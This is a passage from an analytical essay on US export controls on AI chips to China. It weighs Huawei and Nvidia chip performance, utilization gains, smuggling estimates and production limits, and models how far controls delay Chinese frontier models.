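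Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put the training gap much higher. They estimate that 50,000 GB300s could pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about five days, and that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days. They put the whole run at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 1,100 trillion operations per second for each GB300 and about 113 trillion for each 950DT. The five-day estimate is theoretical, while the 49-day estimate allows for failures and restarts, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

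### Why utilization runs out

Software cannot deliver a second gain as large as the Shenzhen team's 2.93-fold gain on the 910C, because that would require utilization above 100 percent. Huawei reports exceeding 50 percent with a model that is not an MoE. At 50 percent, a 910C would do 400 trillion useful operations per second. At 100 percent, it would do 800 trillion, barely more than a B200 does in BF16 at 35 percent.

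Peak rates have no such ceiling. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the 2.93-fold gain equals about 2.2 years of chip progress, and going from 34 to 50 percent would add about nine months.

### The argument that software defeats the controls

*Whack-a-Chip*, the 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues, calls hardware-based export controls futile. It argues that Chinese developers need only enough useful computing to train good models, even if weak chips don't equal strong ones, and that they can get it from better software, permitted chips, smuggled chips and, in time, Chinese chips. If any of these sources is large enough, blocking the others achieves little.

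The claim about software is partly right, since V3 and the work on the 910C show that good programming can recover a lot of wasted capacity. But some of the gains that Gupta and colleagues cite don't help anyone catch up, because every competitor already has them. For example, they cite a 2.5-fold speedup from training partly in 16 bits on an A100, but this is measured against 32-bit arithmetic.

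They also argue that memory can matter more than fast arithmetic, and that Chinese buyers arguably had an edge because the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the usual H100 has 80. That edge was real for running models, but it disappeared once American developers could buy B300s with 288 gigabytes.

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which matched or beat other open models of late 2024, and V3 both supported the claim that permitted chips are good enough for leading models. More recent evidence is less favorable, since the weights of V4 and Kimi K3 suggest the use of banned Blackwell chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is now the best evidence for the claim, but it performs below the leading models.

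The claim that banned chips reach China anyway has held up best. Gupta and colleagues describe stockpiling, purchases through subsidiaries and middlemen, and rented access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

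The smuggling supports the conclusion that the controls leak, but not the reason Gupta and colleagues emphasize most. If software had made the best chips unnecessary, Chinese companies would have had little reason to smuggle so many of them.

They also expected chip makers to keep designing products just below each new limit. Nvidia did so with the H20, and Chinese companies have since ordered millions of its permitted RTX Pro 5500 cards. But these products have much less computing power than the banned ones, so the limits still have an effect.

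Gupta and colleagues thought that Chinese chips could eventually match American ones and that software was the biggest obstacle. So far the software has improved faster than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Four years after the H100 went on sale, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half its FP8 speed. The main cause is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

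### The argument that the controls bind

The opposing argument is that the controls can work without stopping China from building any particular model. They limit both how many chips China has and how good each one is, and the two limits multiply. The effect should also grow over time, because American developers keep getting newer chips.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this case soon after DeepSeek became famous. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that V3's success partly reflects a mistake in the first rule, which let Nvidia sell H800s in China for a year. It gives three reasons why DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't show that controls helped China:

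- All leading developers were already trying to make models cheaper, and DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend.
- The right comparison is with what Chinese developers could have done with more chips, and they might have been ahead of American ones.
- Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so most of those it could not sell to China went to American buyers.

The comparison with a China that had more chips is the most important of these and the hardest to test, because it is hypothetical. The closest substitute for direct evidence is what DeepSeek has said. CSIS quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

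Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100. That seems too high for V3, since DeepSeek's utilization was about the same as Meta's on H100s. Most of the difference must have come from something other than the H800's slower links.

In the leaked talk to investors, Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Hopper chips. According to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives the gap as 6 to 18 months and reports that Liang blamed computing power rather than talent. Liang had made the same complaint in 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise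 money and he therefore had less reason to stress the need for chips.

The chip shortage also affects prices. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek expected V4-Pro to become much cheaper once Huawei made more chips and supply constraints eased.

#### How far the permitted chips fall behind

In their January 2026 study, Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how fast the best chips improve. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center chips released from 2007 through 2025, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

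Y = αe^(βt)

Here t is the year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. The curve for 16-bit speed rises 62 percent a year across all the chips and 69 percent a year for the fastest chip of each year.

The H20 had been the best chip permitted for export. Allowing exports of the H200 cuts the estimated gap in total processing performance (TPP) from 23.6 to 3.54 times. The gap in TPP per dollar falls from 5.16 to 2.57 times, but that calculation uses release prices, and H200s have cost far more on mainland China's unofficial market.

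The figure of 3.54 compares the H200 with the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. Nvidia has since introduced its next generation, Rubin. Epoch AI's comparison with the Ascend 950 implies that a Rubin chip performs about 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, which would give it a TPP of about 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's. The gap measured at 4 bits has therefore more than doubled without any change in the rule.

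The hardware gap is also based on what each side is allowed to buy, which can differ from what arrives. In August, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still considered H200 shipments into China highly uncertain, and Nvidia has since stopped them.

Peak arithmetic speed can understate what a new generation of chips adds. According to a November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of 8-bit computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate combines an index of inference performance with chip sales data. Newer chips probably explain part of the difference, because their faster memory and links, which TPP doesn't measure, matter a great deal for agent work.

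#### How many chips Huawei can make

A country with weaker chips could use more of them, but Huawei also makes fewer. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

If Huawei's customers doubled their utilization and Nvidia's customers didn't improve theirs, the ratio would only fall to 13. The estimate uses peak rates in FP8, or in 16 bits for the 910C, so it doesn't depend on how useful FP4 turns out to be.

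*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 4 percent to 2 percent.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every processor die, but only about 300,000 if it relied on Chinese memory. Huawei has partly worked around this limit. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, which use slower memory that is easier to get, and another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

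Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory should grow quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to offset much of this gain by getting more computing from each gigabyte. It projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte will grow from 2.7 to 9 times. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11 percent.

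#### Where this argument is weak

CSIS wrote that the controls would succeed only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia. The United States has so far kept Huawei from offering one, at least in volume. It has not prevented large-scale smuggling, if Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing is even roughly right.

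The controls also send customers to Huawei. Capacity reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all asked Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950 after V4's release. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. These customers find faults in Huawei's software and help it plan better chips, much as American laboratories have done for Nvidia. Because the market is short of chips, even a large share of it provides only a modest amount of computing, but the experience will still be useful when Huawei can make more chips.

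Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last long. They point out that Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, yet other countries still built their own industries. This precedent is a good reason to doubt that controls can work for decades, but it is less relevant to a policy meant to gain a few years, especially since chips become outdated much faster than textile machinery did.

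On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls constrain China's AI computing, though less than the production figures imply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting China's own chips. The US share is about seven times China's, while Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's.

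### Whether workarounds narrow the gap

A workaround narrows the relative gap only if it helps the restricted developer more than the unrestricted one:

new gap = old gap × (gain on unrestricted chips / gain on restricted chips)

If DeepSeek publishes a model design that needs a third less computing on any chip, Chinese and American companies can both do 1.5 times as much with each chip, and the relative gap between them stays the same. American companies can also apply the design to far more chips, so CSIS argues that DeepSeek's methods could benefit them more than Chinese companies. It adds that American companies had already discovered some of these methods and kept them private, so open publication mostly helps the American side. Chinese developers do gain from American work when they train on American models' outputs.

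Workarounds for a weakness that the unrestricted chip doesn't have help little on that chip. V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers, which saves almost nothing in a 72-chip Blackwell rack, where all the traffic between experts can stay on NVLink, and the limit could make the model slightly worse. DualPipe is also of little use there.

By a rough estimate, the H800s that trained V3 would have been idle about half the time without overlap, and would have done about 193 trillion useful operations per second instead of 386 trillion. A B200 in a 72-chip rack does 945 trillion, as the table shows, which is 2.4 times the H800's speed with overlap and 4.9 times its speed without. Overlap halved the gap by removing the delays caused by slow communication, but no scheduling method can make up for the B200's faster arithmetic.

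The gap between the H800 and the H100 narrows much less, because DeepSeek's methods help both.

Better kernels for Ascend chips narrow the gap most clearly, because they are useless on Nvidia's chips. At the 11.67 percent utilization the Shenzhen team started with, a 910C did about a tenth of the B200's useful work in the table, and at 34.22 percent it does more than a quarter. But Nvidia's customers are improving their software too. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same 72-chip rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. That 4.8-fold difference is larger than the gain on the 910C, though the 910C's gain was in training, not serving.

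### Keeping level and catching up later

Much of the disagreement over the controls comes from confusing two questions: whether a country can keep level with the best models, and whether it can build a model of a given ability some time after the leaders do.

A developer with less computing power will find it very hard to keep up with the leaders, because they use their advantage too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that doubles its chip utilization once gains the equivalent of less than half a year of that growth.

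Reaching a fixed level gets easier every year. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing as the follower when it first trains a certain model. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of a each year, and the follower's own computing grows by a factor of c each year, the delay in years is

delay = ln R / ln (a × c)

CSIS cites estimates that each year algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by 3 and computing grows by a factor of 4.6. With Liang's ratio of 20, these rates imply a delay of about 14 months, within Liang's range of 12 to 18 months. If the follower's computing did not grow, the delay would be 2.7 years.

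Under the same formula and estimates, doubling utilization shortens the delay by about three months, and the 2.93-fold gain on the 910C shortens it by about five. Doubling R, for example through stricter enforcement, adds three months. These rough results assume that the follower gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does and can use them all at its smaller scale, although some of the largest gains appear only in large training runs.

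Other estimates suggest that a fixed level of ability doesn't stay out of reach for long. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects abilities that appear in the best models to be widely available in less than a year. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a developer could run a mostly Chinese training program for a K3-sized model with 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Most of that time would go to experiments, since the final run may take a fifth of the computing or less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such program could use up to a third of them.

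A country may also want chips for running models, not just training them. Running one copy of a capable model, for instance to look for security flaws in a few programs, takes few chips, but running millions of agents takes a large supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 percent of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 alone. Even after Chinese companies have trained a model, the controls may therefore continue to limit how widely they can use it.
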